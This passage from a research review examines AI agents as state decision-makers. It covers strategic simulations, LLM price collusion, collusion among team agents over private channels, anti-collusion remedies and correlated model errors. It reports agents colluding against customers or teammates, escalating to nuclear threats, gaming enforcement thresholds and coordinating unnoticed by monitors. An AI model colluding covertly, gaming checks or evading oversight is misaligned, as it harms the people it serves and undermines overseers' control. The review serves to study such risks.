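Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared language models with people using four classroom simulations that American universities had run with students. The simulations covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Groups of students had represented countries or organisations and chosen economic, security and political actions from a menu. The researchers gave the same material and menus to six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.

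In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second round, this fell to 16 to 33 per cent. Solopova and colleagues take this drop as a sign that models update their strategies differently from people. But the students made their second choices after hearing and discussing what everyone had done in the first round, whereas the models received a single prompt that asked for both rounds at once, so they had no results to respond to.

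That prompt also required each model to decide for every country. The study can therefore show what a model predicts China or the European Union would do, but not how two models would deal with each other. A model that decides for five countries can coordinate their policies without negotiation.

The models explained their choices in notably peaceful terms, even though all six chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. GPT-4o sorted the explanations by type of argument, and the most common type was "strategic stability and de-escalation", at 34 to 38 per cent. However, that category also includes deterrence and the balance of power. A minister who read only the explanations might not notice that the policy had become harsher.

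### Pressure from the strongest ally

Coalitions also have to deal with members that threaten other members. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) studies this by simulating American pressure on Denmark over Greenland, an autonomous territory within the Danish kingdom. NATO's members may all dislike such pressure, but each would prefer that the others confront the United States.

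Suppose, for illustration, that confronting the strongest member brings a loss of 12 points, which the allies that take part share equally, and that upholding the rule gains each of them 4 points. An ally acting alone has a net loss of 8 points. With two partners it breaks even, and with three it gains 1. Resistance therefore works if enough allies expect it to work, as in a stag hunt, and otherwise none of them resists.

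In the simulation, eight models took turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Each game lasted five rounds. In each round, every player chose among eight kinds of action, four of which counted as escalation, such as economic pressure or a military move. With a neutral prompt, 10.7 per cent of actions in the English-language games were escalatory. When the prompt presented an American acquisition as a real possibility, this rose to 28.6 per cent. The rate rose for all eight models, most for Kimi K2.6 and least for Claude Opus 4.7. It covers all six roles, so it can rise because of American pressure, Danish resistance or both.

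The rate was 10.9 per cent with a prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Adl and Williams conclude that legal norms can counteract coercion. However, the legal prompt seems to have replaced the coercive prompt, not been added to it, and it made practically no difference compared with the neutral prompt. In one game, Mistral Large 3 played the United States and justified its actions in legal and institutional language, but it escalated further than any other model that Adl and Williams examined closely.

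The data also have a serious problem. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of their 3,615 archived games as mock runs, which came from a stand-in program instead of a real model, and 270 more as uncertain. They base their main results on the English games for this reason, but the number of decisions they analyse matches all 2,572 English games, including 317 they label as mock. If those 317 games were spread evenly over the prompts, they could account for at most 12 points of the 18-point rise under the coercive prompt, so some of the effect would be real.

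Their other findings are less secure. Escalation was lower when Russia's instructions made it a spoiler, at 16.1 per cent compared with 22.2 per cent otherwise. They had predicted the opposite, and mock games could produce a difference of that size. They also describe a way for the United States to gain concessions peacefully from Denmark or Greenland. This occurred in 58 games, but 49 of them were in Danish or Chinese, and the researchers could not confirm that a real model had played any game in those languages.

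Even with clean data, the simulation could not show whether allies would act together, because it models NATO as a single player. It therefore cannot reproduce the members' temptation to wait for one another, which is central to the theory.

### Choosing partners

Models that play Diplomacy can choose their allies, but only one of these experiments tested whether the groups that models form are stable, and it did not involve states. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents sort themselves into teams to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3. The researchers treated this as a *hedonic game*, in which each agent ranks the groups it could join based only on who is in them.

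In each round, one agent could move to another team or work alone. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. The researchers then asked each agent whether it would prefer any other team, and called the arrangement stable if all six agents said no. They ran 400 episodes in each of six conditions.

| How the teams formed | Stable arrangements (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3 |
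| Each agent asked directly for its preference | 41.8 |
| Each agent joins the team with the highest immediate value per member | 52.1 |
| Agents reason step by step | 58.4 |
| Agents reason several times and take a majority vote | 62.7 |
| Agents follow five set steps about skills, value and costs | 73.2 |

Guo and colleagues explain the differences mainly by consistency, because a team cannot settle if its members keep changing their minds. When they repeated a question, agents that had simply stated a preference gave the same answer 64 per cent of the time, while agents that followed the five steps did so 86 per cent.

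Stability here is weaker than in the models of treaties, because it depends on the agents' stated preferences, not on what they would gain. The study calculates a team's worth by taking the highest score in each skill among its members, averaging these scores and subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the team. The stronger GPT-4 agent is worth 0.57 alone, but it and its best partner are worth only 0.38 together, or 0.19 each. Every agent does better alone, so by this formula the only stable arrangement is six agents working separately. When several agents settled in a team, they were content with a choice that the formula rates as worse for each of them.

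A coalition of governing systems could therefore hold because its members keep giving the same answer, even if the answer is wrong. It could also break up without a game-theoretic reason. Claude-only teams were stable 81.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4-only teams 78.5 per cent, both more often than mixed teams, but Llama-only teams were stable only 62.3 per cent of the time. Mixed teams gave the best answers. If this carried over to states, relying on one good model would make coalitions more stable and their decisions worse, but a quiz with six agents is weak evidence for this.

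### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises only because the studies count differently, which can make the same behaviour look peaceful in one and warlike in the other. In Chupilkin's game, a single attack makes the whole game a war. Adl and Williams instead measure the share of all actions that are escalatory, and each game in their simulation contains 30 actions. If each action had an independent 10.7 per cent chance of being escalatory, about 97 per cent of games would contain at least one escalatory action.

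Payoffs matter more. Payne's crises had a winner and a loser, while a Diplomacy player needs allies for most of the game. In Chupilkin's game, peace could be the best or second-best choice depending on how a model read the prompt. Loyal systems will not compromise in a game that doesn't reward it, and that doesn't prove they are aggressive by nature.

The wording of prompts can change the outcome even when the rules stay the same. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their Diplomacy prompts three times, which cut the share of orders in which Mistral Small's units stayed put from 58.9 to 24.1 per cent. The last version told the model that it would never win by holding still. Devstral Small won nine games out of ten with that version, compared with three before. Payne gave his leaders personalities, including one that was supposed to be unpredictable. The writer of a governing system's instructions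 may therefore influence its diplomacy more than the person who chooses the model.

The experiments also differ in how the models communicated. Chupilkin's players could publish any message but began almost all their wars before reading any. Payne's models sent signals in a contest that rewarded deceiving the other side. The models in the classroom exercises had no one to communicate with.

Models differ within each study, but the differences do not carry over well to other settings. Claude Sonnet was by far the most peaceful player in Chupilkin's basic game, yet Claude Sonnet 4 threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64 per cent of Payne's games. GPT-5 attacked in nearly all of Chupilkin's games, while GPT-5.2 was so restrained in Payne's open-ended crises that it lost all four against other models. Newer versions may account for some of this, but GPT-5.2 went from restraint to nuclear strikes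 within a single study. A safety test that found a model peaceful in one setting would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

### What the experiments leave out

In all the simulations of states, the model plays the whole state, with no minister who could overrule it, no written mandate and no public with interests of its own. These experiments can therefore provide evidence on whether states might cooperate or fight through their AI systems, but they cannot show two systems colluding against the people they serve. An experiment could show that only if the model's own score differed from its country's, as it does in the audit game.

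The tasks also differ greatly from most government work. Most are nuclear crises or territorial disputes, and few require several states to agree on a policy and then carry it out. No player has to set inspection rules, share the cost of a monitoring station or decide how to respond when a partner cheats on a treaty. The game Diplomacy comes closest because its seven players can form and break alliances, but in the benchmark games six of the seven ran on the same small model.

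The models tested are also becoming outdated. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, used in the Greenland study, are among the newest, but stronger models were available by December 2026. Guo and colleagues used models from 2024 and expect newer ones to be more consistent and therefore to form more stable groups. Better models would probably also make fewer invalid moves in Diplomacy, which would make it easier to tell a broken promise from a mistake. It is harder to predict whether they would keep more of their promises, because more capable players are also better at noticing when betrayal would benefit them.

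## Experiments on collusion among AI agents and on remedies

Unlike the simulations of states, market experiments include customers, whom collusion can harm. Sellers gain at their customers' expense when they keep prices high together, and they can learn to do this without being told to. Some of the clearest evidence comes from programs far simpler than a language model.

### How simple programs learn to punish

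Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only both programs' prices from the previous period. It used a method called *Q-learning*, keeping a table of 3,375 estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given each possible pair of previous prices. After each period, it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their estimates. Nobody instructed them to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

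Economists measure the result on a scale where 0 per cent is the profit firms make in ordinary competition and 100 per cent is the profit they would make if one monopolist ran them all. The two programs reached 85 per cent on average. Three programs reached 64 per cent, and four reached 56 per cent.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. An investigator could similarly change one state's policy to see whether other states' systems respond. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the second program cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next period. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time, and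 the program forced to make it typically lost 3 to 4 per cent of its long-run profit.

These punishments work only if the programs remember the past and give weight to future profits. The programs normally gave the next period's profit 95 per cent as much weight as the current one's. When the researchers lowered this to 35 per cent, the gain from collusion fell to 16 per cent, and most of that could have come from the limited choice of prices. Programs without memory also gained little.

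### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs take about 850,000 periods to settle at one typical setting. Language models are much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put copies of GPT-4 in charge of two competing firms for 300 periods. Each copy saw recent prices, its own sales and profits, and plans it had written for itself. It had to maximise long-run profit, and nobody told it that its rival was an AI system.

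The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit mattered most, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the version that stressed profit led to much higher prices and to total profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder about lower prices gave GPT-4 no new information and only changed how much weight the model put on that fact.

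Agents with the profit-focused instructions also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To see whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. The price rose by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the price by about as much. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

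The agents seem to have punished each other only mildly. For every 10 cents that a rival's price was lower, an agent with the profit-focused instructions charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and an agent with the other instructions charged about 0.2 cents less. Fear of a price war may therefore have kept prices high even though the agents seldom started one. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

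When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no. A minister would learn little from asking a governing system the same question.

Both of these studies mostly used identical agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four firms using four inexpensive models. It covered every combination in which one model ran all four firms, two models ran two firms each, or each model ran one firm. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. On the scale described above, markets with only Claude firms reached 79 per cent, those with only Gemini firms 72 per cent, and those with only DeepSeek firms 24 per cent. Markets with only GPT firms scored no gain because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, where firms lose so many customers that everybody does badly.

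Gemini started with the highest prices, and mixed markets that included it were more collusive than markets made up of only one of the same models. Yet Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets, because those models charged a few cents less and Gemini rarely cut its price in response. If governing systems behaved similarly, the system that did most to sustain an agreement might secure the least for its state. A regulator that looked only for the most profitable system could also miss the one that had raised prices.

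### A written ban and a schedule of fines

A government might try to prevent collusion by forbidding it in the system's instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ban with fines in markets where two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one good and faces little competition for it. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how much the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each good.

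In some runs, the prompt contained only the goal of maximising profit and the facts of the market. In others, it also contained a ban on collusion. A third group of runs had a published rulebook, which a separate program enforced by checking production figures. The program first issued a warning, then imposed fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of a round's profit, and it could also suspend a firm. Firms that returned to competition could earn relief from the fines. Both agents saw a notice of their status every round.

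The table shows the average collusion score for each pair of firms, from 15 runs in each cell.

| Models running the two firms | No rules | Written ban | Rulebook with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, two copies | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, two copies | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two copies | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
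| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| **All 90 runs** | **3.10** | **3.02** | **1.82** |

The written ban made almost no difference overall. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with the ban and 5.6 per cent with fines. The average score fell by 1.28 points under the rulebook (about 1.28 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect), and it fell for all six pairs. GPT-5 Mini seemed to collude more when the prompt forbade it, but with only 15 runs that could be chance.

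The fines reduced collusion without eliminating it. The enforcement program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the program checked for specialisation and market dominance, which also determine the collusion score. An agent could improve its score by spreading its production more evenly without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but the fines themselves account for some of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

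### Whether copies favour each other

The results in the table do not support the idea that, if two states use the same AI model, its copies might treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Without rules, pairs of copies had an average collusion score of 2.98, compared with 3.22 for mixed pairs. Lee likewise found no significant difference in collusion between mixed and single-model markets overall. Among mixed markets, only those with all four models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

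Lee's experiment tested whether similar habits make collusion easier. It could not detect deliberate favouritism, because the instructions did not tell an agent which models ran the other firms. Lee also cites a 2025 study by Papachristou and Yuan, which found that language models forming networks preferred links to models like themselves. That is closer to favouritism, but it does not show that a model would conceal a partner's mistakes.

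To distinguish favouritism from similar reasoning directly, researchers could truthfully tell some agents that their partner is a copy, falsely tell others the same thing, and tell a third group nothing. If agents were more lenient whenever they believed they faced a copy, even wrongly, that would be favouritism. If only real copies cooperated better, whatever the agents believed, similar reasoning would be the likelier cause. For now, the market results suggest that a government can't rely on using a different supplier to prevent collusion, and that two states with the same model should not assume their systems will collude.

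### Teams that share a goal

The colluding sellers served their firms, which wanted high profits, and harmed customers. A governing system that colluded against its own government would instead undermine the goal it was given. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of collusion in teams of AI agents with a common task.

In one setting, the agents belonged to a software team and each chose a task. The team scored well if its members completed many important tasks, chose work that suited them and avoided duplication. The researchers opened a private channel between two agents but gave them no reason to use it against the others. They measured the pair's advantage by comparing how far the pair and the rest of the team each fell short of their best available choices. Another language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

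Across 19 models, the private channel raised the rating by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what the agents did. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, close to the half expected by chance.

Even the increase in collusive talk may overstate the problem. In one example message from Nakamura and colleagues, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that the two avoid duplicates, as a good colleague would. The researchers also note that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

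One model, GPT-4.1 Mini, did gain an advantage in a larger test with 50 runs of each condition. The increase was 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers chose this model because it had already looked collusive in the first test, and they describe the result as exploratory.

When the researchers told pairs to maximise their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. In a hospital simulation, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies colluded more successfully than groups of departments alone. By analogy, two governing systems might do more harm if one controlled something that many states needed, such as a joint vaccine stockpile.

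### Remedies that states could use

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) groups the remedies people use against collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, audits, market design and governance. Many of these, like the rulebook's fines, depend on an authority with power over everyone involved. Rival states have no such authority over them, but each government has power over its own system.

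**Sanctions.** Regulators can fine companies that collude. In 2016, for example, the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion. Besides the rulebook experiment, Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues that penalised learning programs for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty increased.

To deter collusion, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must be at least as large as the gain. In the example, two systems that agree to postpone audits each score 2 points more than if they audited together. If their governments would detect one in four such agreements, the penalty must be at least 8 points. Each government could impose it on its own system without a higher authority. But a government that benefits from the collusion, perhaps because the systems are hiding accidents from its citizens,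 has no reason to punish it. Other states would then have to act, using their own resources.

Penalties must also apply to something that a developer can't easily replace. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could release a slightly altered model with a clean record. A government could avoid this by penalising the supplier, though the supplier may not have known what its model would do.

**Leniency.** Cartel members who confess first often escape punishment. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel it belonged to. Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for AI agents. Neither the rulebook experiment nor COLOSSEUM tested this proposal, but we can use simple arithmetic to see what it depends on.

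Suppose two AI systems each gain 10 points if both keep a pact secret. A system that reports the pact gets 0, and one that stays silent while its partner reports loses 40. Silence is then the better choice only if the partner is less than 20 per cent likely to report. Human conspirators may find it hard to be that sure of each other. Two systems that can read each other's code might manage it, and immunity alone would then give neither a reason to report. A government would have to offer a reward of more than 10 points. It could do so without a higher authority and pass the evidence to the other government, provided that both governments wanted to know about the pact.

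Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of agents to collude and had another copy of the same model audit their private messages and post any coordination it found to the whole team. Over 40 paired runs, the audits reduced the pairs' average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, a reduction of 3.38 (interval 0.71 to 6.06). In a separate test, agents accepted a false claim about a team member in 8 of 40 cases, but in none when every agent had an official record of that member's availability.

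The monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would do which task, whether or not it harmed the others. The experiment therefore shows that exposure can break up private coordination, but not that a monitor can tell a harmful agreement from a useful one. That distinction matters in treaty negotiations, which consist largely of private agreements about who will do what. Other experiments have found that AI agents can sometimes coordinate without an overseer noticing, so an audit that finds no collusion does not prove that the systems are honest.

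Two governments could read all the messages between their systems without anyone's permission. They might be less willing to publish them, since the messages could reveal what each government would concede in future talks. An auditor trusted by both governments could read the messages in confidence, though someone would have to check the auditor.

**Market design.** Regulators sometimes change the rules to make collusion harder to sustain. For example, the European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future price rises. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, removing the programs' memory eliminated most of the collusion, because the programs could no longer punish a rival's earlier price cuts.

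A government could apply this to its own system by withholding the record of how another state's system behaved, but its system could not then respond to treaty violations. A narrower rule might do less damage. If two systems inspect each other's laboratories, both governments could require each system to submit its findings before seeing the other's. Neither system could then wait to see whether the other had kept quiet before reporting, although they could still agree in advance on what to report.

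New competitors can also disrupt a cartel. Idowu and colleagues cite France's three mobile phone operators, which avoided low-cost offers until a fourth entered the market in 2012. States cannot add a new state in the same way, but they could invite a third state's system to repeat a sample of the inspections.

**Governance.** Organisations also rotate staff, bring in independent observers and make bidders sign statements that they have not consulted one another. These statements deter collusion because a false one can lead to prosecution. The written ban in *Institutional AI* resembles such a statement without the threat of prosecution, and it had little effect. A minister or supplier who signed on a system's behalf would have something to lose. Independent observers need only the consent of the states they observe, but either state can withdraw it when the observers become inconvenient.

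### From profit to policy

Market experiments give agents a single aim and score them after every round. A government's system would probably have to keep laboratories safe, limit costs and maintain public confidence at the same time, and a careless inspection rule might not cause a leak for years. At one policy decision a month, 850,000 rounds would take about 70,000 years, and the 300 rounds that Fish and colleagues used would take 25 years.

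Slow feedback is a serious obstacle to collusion among programs that learn only by trial and error. It hinders language models less, because their training already covers price wars and they can plan to avoid one from the start. Developers could also train governing systems in fast simulations, where the systems might learn to collude before making any real decisions.

The effect of having several aims is harder to predict. Unspoken collusion could be more difficult for two governing systems than for two sellers, which can simply match a price, because the systems would have to agree on a whole set of rules that satisfied their different priorities. But having several aims also makes bad decisions easier to defend, since a system that cuts inspections can point to the money saved. The sellers were given no aim that competed with profit, so these experiments cannot show which effect would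 be stronger.

Policy also lacks a baseline for measuring collusion. In the simulated markets, researchers could calculate what competing firms would charge or produce and compare that with what the agents did. No similar formula gives the number of laboratory inspections that ten honest systems would choose. To set a fair penalty after the systems jointly cut inspections, a government would first have to estimate how many leaks the cancelled visits would have caught, for instance by continuing the old schedule at a random sample of laboratories.

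## How often different AI models make the same mistake

AI systems can fail together without colluding. The danger depends on how often each one fails and how often their failures coincide.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose each of ten governing systems makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of crises. If the mistakes are independent, five or more fail together in about 6 of every 100,000 crises. Now suppose a fifth of each system's failures come from a component that all ten share, such as an underlying model. Each system still fails in 5 per cent of crises, so a government that tested only its own system would see no difference, but all ten now fail together in 1 of every 100 crises.

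The *correlation* between two systems' failures, r, is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If n equally reliable systems have an average correlation of r, averaging their answers removes only as much error as averaging the answers of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent systems. Ten systems with r = 0.3 therefore count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent systems. Adding more systems soon helps very little, because this effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

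The risk can be serious even when the correlation is low. In the example with the shared component, r is only about 0.19. The average correlation also does not determine how often all the systems fail at once. The table shows two ways three systems could fail over 100 crises. In both, each system fails five times and each pair fails together once, so the correlations are identical.

| Number of crises in which | First pattern | Second pattern |
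|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly two fail | 0 | 3 |
| Exactly one fails | 12 | 9 |

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model that used only the correlation between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on 2.1 per cent. With so few problems, the true rate could be from 3 to 8 per cent. A wrong answer key would make every model appear to fail, and Chen had already regraded all the answers once because the first grading program misread the answers of wordy models.

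### Why a better shared system can leave everyone worse off

*Monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar systems, can do harm even without a dramatic failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants.

The same reasoning applies to two states that each fund one of three experimental vaccines, only one of which works. They choose in random order, and the second state cannot pick the first state's choice. Each state can use its own experts, who rank the working vaccine first half the time, or a shared AI system, which does so 60 per cent of the time. When a ranking puts a vaccine that doesn't work first, the order is otherwise random. The table gives each state's chance of funding the working vaccine, with State A's first.

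| | State B: own experts | State B: shared system |
|---|---|---|
| **State A: own experts** | 40.6%, 40.6% | 37.5%, 47.5% |
| **State A: shared system** | 47.5%, 37.5% | 40%, 40% |

Each state does better with the shared system, whatever the other does. But if both use it, both do slightly worse than if neither did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When the shared system ranks a useless vaccine first, the state that chooses second takes the next one on the same list, instead of getting a second opinion from its own experts.

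The loss disappears once the shared system is right at least 62.5 per cent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem also requires that a ranking's first choice be better on average than its second when two independent rankings disagree about first place. The other condition is that a firm does better when its competitor chooses less accurately. Both conditions always hold in one standard model of ranking. In another model, sharing makes no difference, and in some other cases it is better.

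The harm also looks small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, sharing an algorithm reduces two firms' combined gains by about 4 per cent, and in an example with three firms the loss is much less than 1 per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. The result matters only where states gain by choosing differently, as they do when deciding which vaccines to back. Ten states can all use the same good inspection rule without reducing its benefit to any of them.

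Identical systems may also struggle to take on different roles. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues find that when copies of one system learn together, learning can force them into the same behaviour even when all of them would gain by behaving differently from one another. In the dispute over the fishing ground, two copies that must behave identically would each stand firm one time in six and get 2.67 points on average, less than the 3 each could expect from a coin toss.

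### What the measurements found

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

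Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The study also doesn't show how often two models are wrong at the same time, which matters more to states that depend on each other for help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right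 answer.

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for nine equally good but independent judges. A minister who hears the same advice from nine AI systems therefore has much less reassurance than nine independent advisers would provide.

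Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 already settled questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, so the three are equivalent to only 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made no real difference to the results.

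That comparison probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two forecasters give every unpredictable event a 50 per cent chance, their errors always match, and the correlation is 1 even though neither is biased. But the three models did share a bias, overestimating the chance that an event would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

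Human forecasters on the site had already shown a similar pattern of errors by topic before ChatGPT appeared. The comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that an official who reviews an AI system's advice may make some of the same mistakes. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had since spread to the human forecasters, although the test could easily have missed a small effect.

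In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examined how seven models traded in 64 financial scenarios. A sensible trader buys an asset when its price is below its real value and sells when the price is above that value. The researchers removed this part of each model's behaviour and compared what was left, such as reactions to recent price trends. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

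The evidence on providers is limited because probably only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company. What remained after the adjustment was not always a mistake, since reacting to a trend can be reasonable. Still, averaging any number of these models could remove at most about half of the variation in a single model's behaviour.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The table gives the effective number, calculated with the formula, for all four tasks.

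| Task | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Trading | 7 | about 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Rough numerical estimates | 15 | 0.64 to 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

However, capable models do not always fail together. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers over 62 tasks, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. The low correlation comes from a single pair of models.

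### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Some questions are hard for everybody, so even systems with nothing in common make correlated errors. Suppose two models with no particular blind spot in common each miss 10 per cent of easy questions and 50 per cent of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each model misses 30 per cent overall, and both miss the same question 13 per cent of the time (the average of 1 per cent for easy questions and 25 per cent for hard ones). With the same overall miss rate but equally hard questions, that figure would be 9 per cent. The correlation between the models' errors is 0.19.

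In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data with a baseline that accounted for each question's difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. Garg and Raghavan had both helped to establish the idea they were criticising, Garg through work on the original measurements and Raghavan through work on the 2021 theorem.

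But Jo and colleagues had to estimate how hard each question was from the models' own mistakes. If every model has the same blind spot, questions about it look hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, their mistakes seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation returned only after the researchers added other companies' models. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation.

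In the larger set of models, this criticism did not account for all of the similarity. The models fell into two groups that seemed to match who had built them and what they were built from, and did not match their skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture in this set, but that the data for the smaller set cannot show whether there is any there.

Kohli avoided the circularity by using people's disagreement about the answer as the measure of difficulty. Difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the nine models' joint accuracy and that of independent judges, or 14 per cent with a finer measure. This supports the idea that the models share blind spots, unless the sentences that are hard for the models differ from those that are hard for people.

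The choice of baseline matters more to a government when it is deciding on a remedy than when it is judging the danger. If ten systems miss the same outbreak, all ten states suffer, whether the outbreak was hard to detect or the systems shared a weakness. But switching to a different model can help only if the new model doesn't have that weakness.

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is less reassuring. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had chosen applicants at random. However, some of the rejected applicants were probably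 unsuitable, so rejecting them was not a mistake.

### When sharing information helps and when it spreads mistakes

Systems that coordinate will often share data and forecasts, which makes their errors more alike but can also make them rarer. Suppose each of the ten systems estimates the risk of an outbreak and fails if its estimate is too low by more than a certain margin. A system that uses only its own estimate fails 5 per cent of the time. Each system can act on its own estimate, or all ten can act on the average. The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

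| | A given system fails | At least five fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimates, unrelated errors | 5% | 0.006% | almost never |
| Shared average, unrelated errors | 0.00001% | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| Own estimates, errors correlated at 0.3 | 5% | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| Shared average, errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If the errors are unrelated, sharing almost eliminates failure, though any remaining failure hits every state. If the errors are correlated at 0.3, sharing still makes each state much safer and widespread failure less common, but it makes total failure roughly 300 times more likely. In that case, whether the states should share depends on how much worse it is for all ten to fail at once than for each to fail at a different time. The difference could be large if neighbours normally send vaccines and doctors to a state that fails.

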